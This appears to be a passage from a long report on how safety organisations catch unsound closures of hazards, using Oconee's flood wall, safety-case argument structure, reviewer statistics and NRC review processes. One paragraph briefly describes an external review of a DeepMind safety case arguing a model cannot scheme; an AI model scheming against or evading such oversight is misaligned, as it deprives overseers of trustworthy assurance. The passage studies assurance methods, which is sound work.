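An organisation can avoid some of these problems by checking a random sample of closed items, whether or not anyone has complained. The US Chemical Safety Board's surveys of its major closed recommendations come close to this. The NTSB's annual totals show how often it gave up on a recipient, but not how many of the accepted fixes still work.

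An audit's findings depend on what the auditors check. The Turkish DC-10 would have passed an audit of its papers, and Duke would have passed a check of whether it had sent the analysis it promised in 1994. Auditors would have had to examine the work itself to find either problem.

Even a careful audit with a perfect result leaves some doubt. Suppose auditors inspect 60 randomly chosen closures from a register of many thousands and find all of them sound. If 5 per cent of the whole register were unsound, the chance of that result would be

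0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6 per cent.

The auditors can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 5 per cent of closures are unsound, but in a register of 10,000 entries that could still be nearly 500 closures.

### Two hundred good closures

A small failure rate matters more when a system depends on many closures. If a safety case relies on 200 closures and each has a 98 per cent chance of being sound, the expected number of unsound ones is

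200 × 0.02 = 4.

If the closures are independent, meaning that a fault in one makes a fault in another no more likely, the chance that all 200 are sound is

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8 per cent.

| Chance that each closure is sound | Expected unsound closures in 200 | Chance that all 200 are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 98% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 95% | 10 | 0.004% |

For a 95 per cent chance that all 200 closures are sound, each would need to be about 99.97 per cent reliable, or wrong about once in 3,900 times. Few organisations could demonstrate that. Managers can more realistically assume that a few closures in a long list are wrong, and ask whether the system would still be safe if any one of them failed.

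Closures are often not independent. In an extreme case, all 200 rely on one calculation that has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. The expected number of unsound closures is still four, but there is a 98 per cent chance that every closure is sound and a 2 per cent chance that none is. The safety case is much more likely to be free of errors than if the closures were independent, but if there is an error, all the safeguards may fail together.

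### What a clean review is worth

Suppose that a closed hazard has a 10 per cent chance of still being present before a review. The reviewer detects 80 per cent of remaining hazards and raises a false alarm over 10 per cent of resolved ones. These figures are hypothetical.

Out of 1,000 such closures, 100 hazards remain. The reviewer finds 80 and misses 20. Of the 900 resolved hazards, she wrongly questions 90 and passes 810. She therefore gives 830 clean results, of which 20 are wrong:

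20 ÷ (20 + 810) = 2.4 per cent.

The general formula, a case of Bayes' theorem, is

chance that the hazard remains after a clean review = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)],

where p is the chance before the review, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate.

The clean review has cut the chance that a hazard remains to about a quarter of its earlier value. Most of that reduction comes from the detection rate. If the reviewer detected only 40 per cent of remaining hazards, she would miss 60 of the 100, and the chance after a clean result would be 60 ÷ 870, or 6.9 per cent. If she signed without reading anything, as Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had done with BAE's reports on the Nimrod, the chance would stay at 10 per cent.

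On the same figures, the reviewer questions 170 closures and is right about 80 of them, or 47 per cent. Although more than half of her alarms are false, each one raises the chance that the hazard remains from 10 to 47 per cent, so it would be a serious mistake for a manager to ignore them.

### The second reviewer

Now a second reviewer with the same error rates examines the 830 closures that passed. If his mistakes are independent of hers, he finds 16 of the 20 hazards she missed and leaves 4. He also wrongly questions 81 of the 810 resolved hazards and passes 729. The chance that a hazard remains after two clean reviews is

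4 ÷ (4 + 729) ≈ 0.5 per cent.

The result is different if both reviewers rely on the same flawed source. Suppose she missed 18 of the 20 because of an error in a failure rate that he also uses. He can catch only the other 2, and at 80 per cent detection he finds 1.6 of them on average. That leaves 18.4 hazards. If he raises no new false alarms, the chance is

18.4 ÷ (18.4 + 810) ≈ 2.2 per cent,

which is barely lower than after one review. If he does raise false alarms at the usual rate, he passes only 729 of the resolved hazards, and the figure is 2.5 per cent, no better than before he started.

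Reviewers who work for different employers can still rely on the same source. For example, NRC staff twice accepted conclusions based on Duke's dam failure rate. Anyone who counted those approvals as independent would have trusted them far too much.

Separate reports that a problem is fixed can also rely on the same test. One Microsoft employee described a bug with several causes. The developer fixed one, and the tester at first checked only that one. The tester would be right to report that the repair worked, but repeating the check would not reveal the other causes.

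## Does a safety case make a closure more reliable?

Two reviewers can rely on the same faulty figure without knowing that they share a source. Whoever writes a safety case has to write down what each conclusion relies on, which should make a shared source visible and an unsound closure easier to find. There is little evidence on how often this happens. Researchers have found many flaws in published safety cases, but hardly anyone has compared how safe systems turn out to be with and without one.

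### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a claim about the whole system, for example that a plant can keep its reactors cool after a flood. It divides that claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a test, a calculation or an inspection to support it directly. The argument is the reasoning that should explain why each larger claim follows from the smaller ones.

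Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s. According to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021), researchers at the University of York and at Adelard, a British consultancy, developed the structured form in the 1990s, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic. Engineers often draw the structure as a diagram, using either Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE).

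Many safety standards essentially specify only the evidence. A manufacturer runs the listed tests and submits the results, but the reasons those tests are enough stay with the committee that chose them. *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a report in NASA's archive, identifies the explicit argument as the main novelty of safety cases. An assurance case is the same kind of document as a safety case, but it can also cover other properties, such as security.

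### The flood wall as an argument

Here is Duke's reasoning about the flood wall at Oconee, rewritten as a small safety case. The evidence for the last two claims is invented.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| If the Jocassee Dam fails, the Standby Shutdown Facility stays dry | The three claims below |
| The water will be at most 4.71 feet deep | Duke's flood study from the early 1980s |
| The walls are 5 feet high and have no openings | A survey and regular inspections |
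| The walls can withstand the water | A structural calculation |

The argument is that a strong, intact wall will keep out water shallower than the wall's height. This holds only if the water has no other way in, such as a drain under the wall. A safety case written in CAE would cover the drain in a side warrant, a note explaining why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one.

Duke's 1992 study, which put the water at 12 to 16 feet, is a defeater, meaning a fact or doubt that breaks a step in the argument if true. Specialists call it a *rebutting* defeater because it contradicts the claim about depth, and it suggests that the plant needs a better wall. An *undercutting* defeater would attack the link between the claim and its evidence. For example, a reviewer might notice that the older study had left out the collapse of the Keowee Dam. The study would then no longer be a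 good reason to believe the 4.71-foot figure, and the plant would need a better one, even though the omission wouldn't prove that the water will be deeper.

The missing access cover defeats a different claim, the one about openings, so replacing the cover restores that claim but not the one about depth.

A defeater can be defeated in turn. Duke argued that its 1992 study described a worst case for planning evacuations, not a credible flood. If Duke was right, the study did not rebut the claim about depth, but the claim still had no support that anyone could check, because the older study was missing. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) requires each defeater to be defeated, mitigated or accepted as a residual doubt. NRC inspectors closed the flood question in 1994 without doing any of these, since their entry did not mention the 1992 study.

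### What a reviewer gains

A written argument lets a reviewer test each step separately and see what else depends on it. If the depth figure changes, someone can follow the links to the wall, the accident frequency and the decision that a higher wall was not worth its cost. Oconee's engineers had to find such connections from memory.

In a 2014 mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Tracy White said that people used to prescriptive rules tend to write that a system is safe because they completed tasks x, y and z, without explaining why those tasks are sufficient for their project. White, who worked under a safety case regulator, expected a good safety case to include many of the same tasks and give the reasons for them.

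The structure of a safety case can help reviewers, as the external review of one Google DeepMind safety case shows. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), two of the reviewers took separate branches of the argument, checked the logic of every element and then criticised each other's work. They recorded their doubts as defeaters attached to particular steps, so the safety case's authors could see where each doubt applied.

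Many safety cases are harder to review than this. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes reviewers doing "industrial archaeology" to find the argument in documents hundreds of pages long. It also describes authors who assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do. The links at Oconee would have been little use if scattered through such a document.

### Two reviewers and 45 fallacies

A reviewer may miss the flaws in an argument even when it is clearly set out. In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues reported a small test of this in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. Two of them independently read parts of three published safety cases and marked any reasoning they considered faulty. They then met and agreed on which comments identified real fallacies.

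One safety case covered a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe. It included four reasons for believing that the design of the crews' training was valid, but three were only that parts of the training had been specified. Another case was based on the argument that European airspace as a whole would be safe because each region was, but it left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

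The table is based on the study's tallies. The column for fallacies found by both reviewers is the sum of their individual counts minus the number of distinct fallacies.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Distinct fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer vertical spacing | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store in Switzerland | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
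| Total | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

Only 8 of the 45 fallacies, or 18 per cent, were found by both A and B. Some of the difference arose because the spacing case contains one faulty inference 15 times, and B marked every instance while A marked four and stopped. But this repetition does not explain the low overlap. Counting that inference once leaves 31 distinct fallacies, of which A found 24, B found 12 and both found 5, an overlap of 16 per cent.

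These figures also allow a rough estimate of what both reviewers missed. A found 5 of B's 12 fallacies, a detection rate of about 42 per cent. If A detected the same share of all the flaws, the total would be

24 ÷ (5 ÷ 12) ≈ 58,

and 27 flaws would have escaped them both. The estimate assumes that every flaw was equally easy to spot and that the reviewers worked independently. It is probably too high, because A and B seem to have looked for different kinds of fallacy, which reduces the overlap.

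Reviewer B found 7 fallacies that A had missed, even though A had more training in logic, which is a reason not to rely on a single reader. But two reviewers are too few to establish a general detection rate, and nobody had planted known errors to check their answers against. Greenwell and colleagues wanted a fuller list of fallacies, not a measure of agreement.

Greenwell and colleagues later compiled a checklist of 33 fallacies in eight groups. Some closely fit earlier cases. Duke's argument for the wall is an example of "ignoring available counter-evidence", and taking reassurance from the Nimrod's flying record resembles "arguing from ignorance", in which an author treats a lack of evidence against a claim as proof of it. According to the checklist, that reasoning is acceptable if someone has searched thoroughly for contrary evidence and found none.

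A checklist of fallacies covers only reasoning, so it would not have revealed the missing plate on the Turkish DC-10. Greenwell and colleagues planned to test whether the checklist helps people review arguments, in controlled trials where some students and engineers would use it and others would not.

### Leveson's objections

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became the best-known critic of safety cases after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, when many people were proposing them for American offshore drilling. She examined safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised her objections in the 2014 mailing-list discussion.

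Leveson's main concern is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes and overlook evidence against it. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is, and she thinks reviewers have the same bias. She prefers rules based on past experience. When engineers must follow a fixed process, she wrote, they cannot choose which information the regulator sees.

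In the same discussion, Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft do not suffer badly from confirmation bias too. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), he cited a study that he said had found the bias did not affect people's ability to detect logical fallacies.

Even if that study is right, it addresses only half of Leveson's objection. It covers how people judge an argument they are given, but an author's bias also affects what goes into the argument. Reviewers who reasoned perfectly could have approved Duke's wall if nobody had shown them the 1992 study. A fixed process helps only if the people who wrote it thought to require companies to submit every flood study they have.

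Critics also fear that producing the document becomes the goal. MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe. Haddon-Cave dismissed the Nimrod safety case as essentially "a 'paperwork' exercise", according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), but he still believed in the method and wanted its users to manage risk instead of assuming safety.

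*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, written in 2011 and revised in 2014, defended safety cases against Leveson's criticism. Wilkinson had helped develop Britain's offshore safety case rules and had been the main architect of Australia's offshore regulator, so he was defending his own work. He complained that Leveson gave too much space to the Nimrod, whose safety case was seriously flawed. He accepted her point about confirmation bias, but said this was why the British and Australian systems put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by the regulator.

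That answer depends on having enough capable regulators, which leads to another of Leveson's objections. By her figures, Norway had about 100 highly trained staff overseeing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500:

3,500 ÷ 60 ≈ 58 installations each.

An inspector with 58 installations cannot challenge every argument in depth. Both she and Wilkinson would expect little from a safety case that nobody had the time or knowledge to challenge, so they disagree less than they appear to.

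### Do safety cases lead to fewer accidents?

Leveson wrote in 2011 that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found this claim unsubstantiated. Leveson has also pointed out that civil aviation has an excellent safety record without safety cases. Neither comparison says much about the effect of safety cases, because oil drilling and passenger aviation differ in many other ways. Leveson herself warned in the 2014 discussion that linking accident rates to a country's style of regulation is "dicey at best".

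Wilkinson preferred a 2003 study by the consultancy Vectra, which reviewed the literature on the *perceived* benefits and drawbacks of Britain's rules. Vectra found good support for the view that safety cases improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before preparing a safety case. Opinions on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

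Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) investigated the same question across industries for NASA in *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*. They identified seven claims that supporters make, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better and make certification more efficient. Habli and colleagues call the work valuable but point out that it relied entirely on published literature and interviews. They also consider the seven claims too broad to test easily.

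Practitioners can describe how people work, but they may value a method because they have spent years on it. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), for example, draws on interviews with nine people and a later survey of the same nine. The results are evidence of what experienced engineers believe about assurance cases, but they don't measure how many accidents assurance cases prevent.

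Habli and colleagues, who are safety case researchers themselves, conclude that the evidence for the method's value is weak. They outline a study that could provide better evidence. Engineers would justify a piece of aircraft software with a safety case, a detailed hazard log or the documents that an existing standard requires, and researchers would then count the safety events the software caused over five years. They suggest that a more rigorous argument could plausibly make little difference to familiar software, such as that for wheel brakes, but reduce accidents with a new system, such as one that lets an unmanned aircraft taxi by itself. The study would be expensive, since few companies will pay to do the same safety work several times.

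The alternative is to follow a standard, but there is little evidence for that either. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway observe that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, even though aviation software has a good record. A regulator therefore cannot choose between the two approaches on measured results. The stronger argument for a safety case is the practical one that a written chain of reasoning makes it easier to work out which closures a new fact affects.

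### Writing down the doubts

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby tried to counter confirmation bias through the method for building a safety case. They ask people writing a safety case to search for defeaters, which are reasons its argument might be wrong, and to construct counterclaims and countercases, which argue the opposite of what the safety case is meant to prove. The finished document records both the defeaters and the responses to them. At Oconee, an engineer assigned to argue that the wall was too low would have had a reason to look for the 1992 study.

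Eliminative argumentation uses doubts in a similar way. Authors list reasons why a claim could be false and become more confident in it as they eliminate each one. With the flood wall, they might list deeper water, an opening, a weak wall and an unnoticed drain. Eliminating three of the four would not make the claim 75 per cent certain, because the fourth could still flood the building. Bloomfield and Rushby also reject a single score for confidence, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024).

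Both methods leave important decisions to whoever writes the safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that Bloomfield and Rushby set no threshold for sufficient evidence, and that once people accept a defeater as a residual doubt, they ignore it when weighing the evidence. A company could label an awkward finding a residual doubt to keep it from being weighed, though the doubt would remain on record.

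It is unclear how widely engineers record defeaters. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed practitioners about how they assess confidence in assurance cases because little was known about how the many available methods were used in practice. Published examples are scarce. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), researchers searched two decades of papers and often found partial safety cases that didn't mention defeaters. They ended up with six safety arguments, including some their own team had written for small drones.

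Artificial intelligence can now generate large numbers of possible objections to a safety case, known as defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 machine-written defeaters for two industrial cases, a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Human reviewers scored the parts of each defeater as missing, generic, or specific and reasonable. These scores show whether an objection is well written, but someone still has to check whether it is true. A company that generates hundreds of objections without time to investigate them may end up with even more unresolved items than BAE left open on the Nimrod.

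### Keeping the argument up to date

A safety case can become out of date like any closure. Supporters have long recommended maintaining it for as long as the system is in use, and Greenwell and colleagues propose reviewing it after every failure to find the flaw in the argument that allowed the failure. Operating data can also cast doubt on a case before the system fails. For example, if a case is based on a pump breaking down once in ten years and the pump breaks down twice in one, the maintenance records contradict the case.

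For this to work, someone has to connect the records to the claims, and recent research suggests that many organisations do this badly. In a study of six cases in three industries, reported in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), teams collected plenty of security evidence, but their organisations lacked a common framework for managing it. Even leading AI developers often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

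*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews 112 studies and reports that many kinds of safety case in the AI literature do not specify how recent or independent their evidence is, or how it supports the claims. It proposes that every safety case should list the changes that require revalidation.

Operating data is most useful for claims that ordinary use tests. Inspections can reveal a hole in a flood wall within months, but they cannot test a claim about how deep the water would be after a dam failure. Someone has to revise that claim when a new study appears, but the people who commission the study may not know that the safety case exists.

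## Which reviews catch an unsound closure?

The NRC returned to Oconee's flood hazard indirectly, through a missing cover and an appeal over a minor finding. Safety organisations have more dependable ways to find an unsound closure, but each finds only some kinds. For example, an inspector who confirms that a flood wall is standing does not learn how deep the water could get.

### Checking the work itself

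Verification starts when the person responsible for an action reports that it is finished. Someone else then checks the equipment against what was promised, tests it if possible, and decides whether the item can close. This catches promised actions that never happened, and repeat visits catch safeguards that have deteriorated.

NRC inspectors found the hole in Oconee's flood barrier during a periodic inspection. Inspectors found a worse problem at Fort Calhoun, a plant beside the Missouri River in Nebraska. Its floodgates reached 1,009.5 feet above sea level, and its procedures called for workers to stack sandbags on top of them to keep out water up to 1,013 feet. According to the NRC's *Issue 204*, the tops of the gates were too narrow for a stack that could hold back 4 feet of water, and the job would have endangered the workers. The NRC graded the finding "Yellow". Whoever approved the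 procedure could have found the fault by trying to stack sandbags on a gate. The Missouri flooded the site in June 2011 but stayed below the top of the gates.

An inspector can confirm that a company has done what it promised, but the promised work may not be enough. The ten-foot wall that Duke once considered for Oconee would have passed inspection and might still have been too low.

Verification also takes staff time, which the NRC is reducing. In March 2026 the agency voted for changes that, with others made in 2025 and proposed for security, cut its routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) justifies this by the improved performance of American plants since 2000. Inspectors may find as much in fewer hours if they choose well what to look at, but nobody would have given high priority to a cover on a wall at Oconee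 while the accepted figures made a flood look almost impossible.

### Before anyone deletes a paragraph

Duke removed the dam failure from Oconee's safety report but left in the flood wall, so the report no longer explained the wall's height. Checking cross-references in both directions would have made that harder. When someone proposes to delete or rewrite part of a safety document, the editor looks up what the passage relies on and what relies on the passage, then asks the people responsible for the dependent items whether they can do without it. Someone other than the editor approves the deletion.

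Suppose the ferry's training manager wants to shorten the crew manual by dropping the rule about standing under the ramp. The link back from the rule leads to the hazard of the falling ramp, and the links forward lead to the closure that depends on the rule. The safety manager would then either keep the rule or reopen the entry.

Many logs record links in only one direction. The UK Ministry of Defence, for example, asks for references from a safety measure to the hazard that justifies it. Someone starting from the hazard has to search the log for measures that mention it, unless the software lists them automatically.

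The check mainly protects safeguards from people who have forgotten their purpose. It can also expose a closure that was wrong from the start, because someone has to explain why the old reason no longer applies. At Oconee, an engineer would have had to write down why the plant still needed a wall if the dam could not fail. Oconee is good evidence of what can happen without the check. Cases where it worked are harder to find, because there is nothing to investigate when a colleague stops a deletion in time.

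### The study that nobody mentioned

A reviewer should search for earlier studies before signing a closure, and again whenever someone questions it. The reviewer lists the other bodies that regulate or insure the same site, or own structures near it, and asks each for its studies of the hazard. The company signs a statement naming every study it knows of, including those it considers wrong or irrelevant. If any study contradicts the closure, the reviewer either records why it does not apply or refuses to sign.

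Duke could still have disputed the relevance of its 1992 study, but it would have done so in 1994, to inspectors who had the study.

The NRC already sent its reviewers to other agencies for some information. Melanie Galloway attached a summary of the NRC's flood guidance to her 2009 objection, published in the agency's *Non-Concurrence Process*. One guide in the summary refers reviewers to the Army Corps of Engineers, the Geological Survey and a national inventory of dams for reservoir data, but not to FERC, for which Duke had made its study.

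NRC staff learned useful things once they consulted other agencies. Galloway wrote that face-to-face meetings with FERC had strengthened the staff's analysis. In July 2009 the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many dams, reviewed Duke's flood model for the NRC and recommended studying what would happen if the spillway failed to operate and water flowed over the top of the dam. In *Non-Concurrence Process*, Mitman (2011) used that advice to support his dissent.

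Secrecy can obstruct the search for unsound closures. In November 2024 NRC staff decided that Mitman's dissent might contain information that FERC restricts, so the public can read only a redacted version. The two regulators have an agreement on handling such material, but outside researchers have no equivalent access.

A compulsory search for what else exists is the most direct remedy for closures that were wrong when made. If the search is optional, it depends on a reviewer happening to think of it.

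### Starting again every ten years

Periodic safety reviews are scheduled, so they don't depend on anyone suspecting a problem. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guide SSG-25 (2013), a nuclear plant's operator reviews the plant about every ten years against current standards and knowledge. The review has 14 headings, including the plant's design, the condition of its equipment, ageing, hazards such as floods, and research findings from elsewhere. The operator then judges how the weaknesses combine and proposes improvements. The regulator reviews the results and decides whether the plant may keep running and on what terms.

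Such a review can find decayed safeguards, unfinished work and outdated closures. If problems arise at random times, the next review comes five years later on average. A review is more likely to find a closure that was wrong when made if the reviewers go back to the original evidence than if they accept the previous conclusion and look only for changes.

A scheduled review can miss an unsound closure. The renewal of Oconee's licences in 2000 was an obvious occasion to look again at the flood, but NRC staff accepted the old failure rate. Japan also had periodic reviews before the Fukushima accident, but in its 2015 report on the accident the IAEA listed them, along with the re-evaluation of hazards, among the areas where Japanese rules had fallen short of international practice.

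After Fukushima, an NRC task force proposed a rule requiring plant owners to confirm their flood and earthquake hazards every ten years. The agency decided it could achieve the same purpose without a rule. The US Energy Department does require its own nuclear sites to review natural hazards at least every ten years.

### Make it safe, then argue

The Energy Department also has a procedure for doubts that arise between reviews. Under 10 CFR 830.203, a contractor that discovers or is told that a nuclear facility's safety analysis may be inadequate must first put or keep the facility in a safe condition and notify the department. It then works out whether the problem raises a question that the approved analysis did not settle, for example because an accident could be more likely or more severe than the analysis assumed. If the contractor has restricted operations, it must submit an evaluation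 of the facility's safety before lifting the restrictions.

The word "potentially" sets a low standard of proof. An engineer who found the 1992 study would only have to show that the analysis might be wrong, not that the water could reach 12 feet. The procedure can therefore deal with any of the four kinds of failure, as long as someone notices and reports a sign of it.

A rule like the Energy Department's gives the operator a reason to settle a safety question quickly, because it imposes restrictions before the question is resolved. Oconee, by contrast, ran with temporary precautions for more than two years while Duke and the NRC settled which flood to plan for.

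Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the procedure works. A count of declared problems leaves out any doubts that contractors kept to themselves because declaring them might stop their work.

### Watching for new floods and earthquakes

Instead of the ten-yearly rule, the NRC's own specialists look for new information about natural hazards. They follow LIC-208, *Process for the Ongoing Assessment of Natural Hazards Information* (2019). NRC staff had found that the agency had no dedicated process for finding such information systematically.

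The specialists keep a database of each site's hazards and attend conferences and meetings with other agencies, including FERC. An assessment can be prompted by an event such as an extreme flood near a plant, an observation such as a newly downgraded dam, or a new method that changes earlier estimates. The specialists combine the new information with what they already know about the site, so they can consider the total effect of several small changes. They also look for "cliff edges", points where slightly more water would do far more damage, such as the top of a wall.

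If the change could matter to safety, the specialists refer it to another NRC programme, which decides what to do. If not, they record their reasons. The head of their division can call in an advisory committee for difficult cases.

Some of the conditions for an assessment could exclude an early warning. Informed specialists elsewhere must generally recognise the new information, which filters out unfounded claims but may also filter out a correct one that others have not yet accepted. If judging an issue's importance would take more than three to six months of study, the issue goes to the research office and may return later. This adds another handover, with the usual risk that nobody follows it up.

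The NRC's *Process for the Ongoing Assessment of Natural Hazard Information (POANHI)* covers dam failures as a cause of flooding. It leaves out other man-made hazards, such as a new pipeline near a plant, because these arise from distinct local events that the agency believes it already handles well.

There is little evidence so far that the process catches unsound closures. *Process for the Ongoing Assessment of Natural Hazards Information Periodic Report* (Martinez Navedo, 2025) covers the work since February 2024. NRC staff had assessed three events: extreme rain at the Perry plant in Ohio, a hurricane surge near a closed reactor in Florida and a small earthquake in Texas. None required regulatory action, although the staff added the earthquake to their safety review of a planned research reactor. These results are consistent with sound closures, but also with a process too weak to detect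 unsound ones.

The agency's recalculation of earthquake hazards is more promising, because the agency does it without waiting for an event. By June 2025 it had used a newer model of ground shaking to issue new evaluations for eight sites, and Oconee was on its list of sites to follow.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2024 that the NRC had not fully developed the process and did not use climate projections in its safety reviews. The NRC disagreed. Martinez Navedo reports that it believes the safety margins in its rules cover any plausible future hazard over a plant's licensed life. The auditors acknowledged that they had left out the height of each plant and its flood defences, which is a fair criticism of their estimate of risk. But the margin at Oconee was three and a half inches, and a review of this kind ought to test the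 NRC's general confidence in its margins.

### One failure, twenty plants

A look-back review starts after a different closure has failed. Reviewers work out why that closure was unsound, search for others that rely on the same assumption, and retest them. AI laboratories have begun to do this with past evaluations.

The findings at Oconee and Fort Calhoun led the NRC to accept a proposal in August 2010 to treat dam failures as a possible problem at 20 sites. The staff had examined those two plants in depth and two others briefly, and concluded that similar conditions might exist elsewhere. At that stage they only had to show a reasonable possibility, which is a sensible standard for deciding whether to investigate further.

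After Fukushima, the NRC extended the work to floods of every kind at all operating plants. Owners used current methods to recalculate the flood each plant could face. If the new flood was no worse than the one in the plant's licensing basis, the review ended. Otherwise, the owner had to show that the plant could cope with it. Six sites needed the most detailed assessment, and a panel of three NRC division directors then decided whether to consider new requirements for them. Nieh reported that the panel accepted the staff's advice to take no further action at any of the six.

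He also wrote that owners had made voluntary improvements at many sites. This is the best evidence that the look-back achieved something, since the owners would have had less reason to spend the money without the new calculations. The absence of new requirements is harder to interpret. It may mean the improvements were enough, but the same office ran the review and judged its results, so the judgment was not independent.

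A look-back can find closures that were wrong when made, and it is especially good at finding an error that several closures share, such as Duke's failure rate. But it can't begin until something has failed, and whether that first failure is a missing cover or a flood is a matter of luck.

### Refusing to sign

At the NRC, an employee who helps write or review a document can formally dissent by filing a non-concurrence while the document is still a draft, according to the agency's summary of the process. The employee gives the reasons in the first part of a form. A supervisor may add comments, and the manager responsible for the document writes a response and may change the text. The employee then agrees, withdraws or continues to object. The agency can issue the document even if the employee still objects.

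If the agency has already adopted a position, the employee can file a differing professional opinion instead, so this procedure is more relevant to a hazard that is already closed. Employees can also take safety concerns to the agency's inspector general or to Congress, which the NRC treats as a separate right.

Galloway attached two alternative paragraphs to her objection, either of which the manager could have put into the letter to Duke. A dissent like this is easier to act on than a general warning. Her case is the best evidence that the procedure can identify a real weakness, because she turned out to be right. But the letter went out without most of her changes, so her warning saved no time.

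Some dissents reach the top of the NRC. In a paper on inspection changes, the staff told the commissioners about a dissent over how inspectors decide whether a finding is more than minor.

Dissent can catch any kind of unsound closure, but only if someone knows about the problem and is willing to oppose colleagues. An NRC directive (2014) prohibited reprisals and called for recognition of employees whose objections improve a decision. Such rules make dissent safer, but they cannot ensure that anyone speaks up.

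The NRC changed its Differing Views Program in March 2026. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), staff use the two channels about ten times a year or less.

| Type of dissent | Earlier duration, in business days | New target, in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 | 11 to 15 |
| Differing professional opinion | 135, a target the agency often missed | 11 to 21 |

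Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said, "We don't want to spend years resolving an issue if it's not that important." The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), an American group that promotes advanced reactors, had recommended answering disputes faster and matching the effort spent on each to its safety significance. Speed alone need not make the answers worse. Mitman signed his objection on 10 January 2011 and received a substantial reply within three weeks.

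Two other changes are riskier for closed hazards. A new screening tool ranks each dissent by its importance to safety, and the staff will not spend more resources on an issue that the agency has already addressed. Before 2007, anyone who objected to the flood closure at Oconee would have failed both tests, because the accepted failure rate made the flood look unimportant and the agency had already reviewed the subject. The screening would be safer if the staff first asked whether the objector had evidence that the earlier reviewers lacked.

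### Why closures should usually stand

Reviews that reopen closures also take engineers' time away from open hazards when they recheck sound closures, and many alarms turn out to be false. Between the early 1980s and 2015, Duke or its regulators repeatedly produced new flood estimates for Oconee. If the company had rebuilt its wall for each one, the work might never have ended.

Operators also need to know which rules they must meet before they invest in equipment meant to last for decades. An owner who expects a new demand after every study may commission fewer studies, leaving everyone knowing less about the hazard. The NRC gives similar reasons for limiting new demands, saying that the limits promote discipline, predictability and the best use of everyone's resources.

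The limits are in the backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109. A backfit is a change to a licensed plant, its design or its procedures that results from a new or different NRC requirement or interpretation. The NRC's *Backfitting Guidelines* treat backfits as an expected part of regulation, provided that a formal review comes first. According to the text in force in July 2026, in eCFR's *Backfitting*, the agency normally has to show two things:

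- The change would substantially increase the overall protection of the public or of national security.
- The increase justifies the direct and indirect costs at that plant.

The agency considers, among other things, the change in public risk, workers' exposure to radiation, the cost of shutting down the plant during the work and the burden on its own staff.

The test sometimes stops a proposal. After Fukushima, the NRC wanted plants to be able to estimate radiation doses when several sources release material at once. A commenter objected that the agency had not shown that the benefit justified the cost. The agency agreed and dropped the requirement, according to the NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment*. This shows that the justification was inadequate but does not show that the ability would be useless.

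A cost test can also repeat the error that made a closure unsound. Suppose that a better flood wall costs $20 million, lasts 30 years and would prevent an accident costing $50 billion whenever the dam failed. These figures are invented. With Duke's failure rate, the expected benefit, ignoring interest, is

1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × 30 × $50 billion = $19.5 million,

and the wall narrowly fails the test. With the NRC's 2010 rate it is

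2.8 × 10⁻⁴ × 30 × $50 billion = $420 million,

or 21 times the cost. An analyst who takes the failure rate from the closed file will probably conclude that the file should stay closed.

### When cost does not count

The rule has three exceptions, in which the NRC must document its reasons but need not weigh costs against benefits. The first covers changes that bring a plant into compliance with its licence, the NRC's rules or the owner's written commitments. The second covers changes needed for "adequate protection" of the public, which the NRC must always require. The third applies when the NRC defines or redefines what level of protection is adequate.

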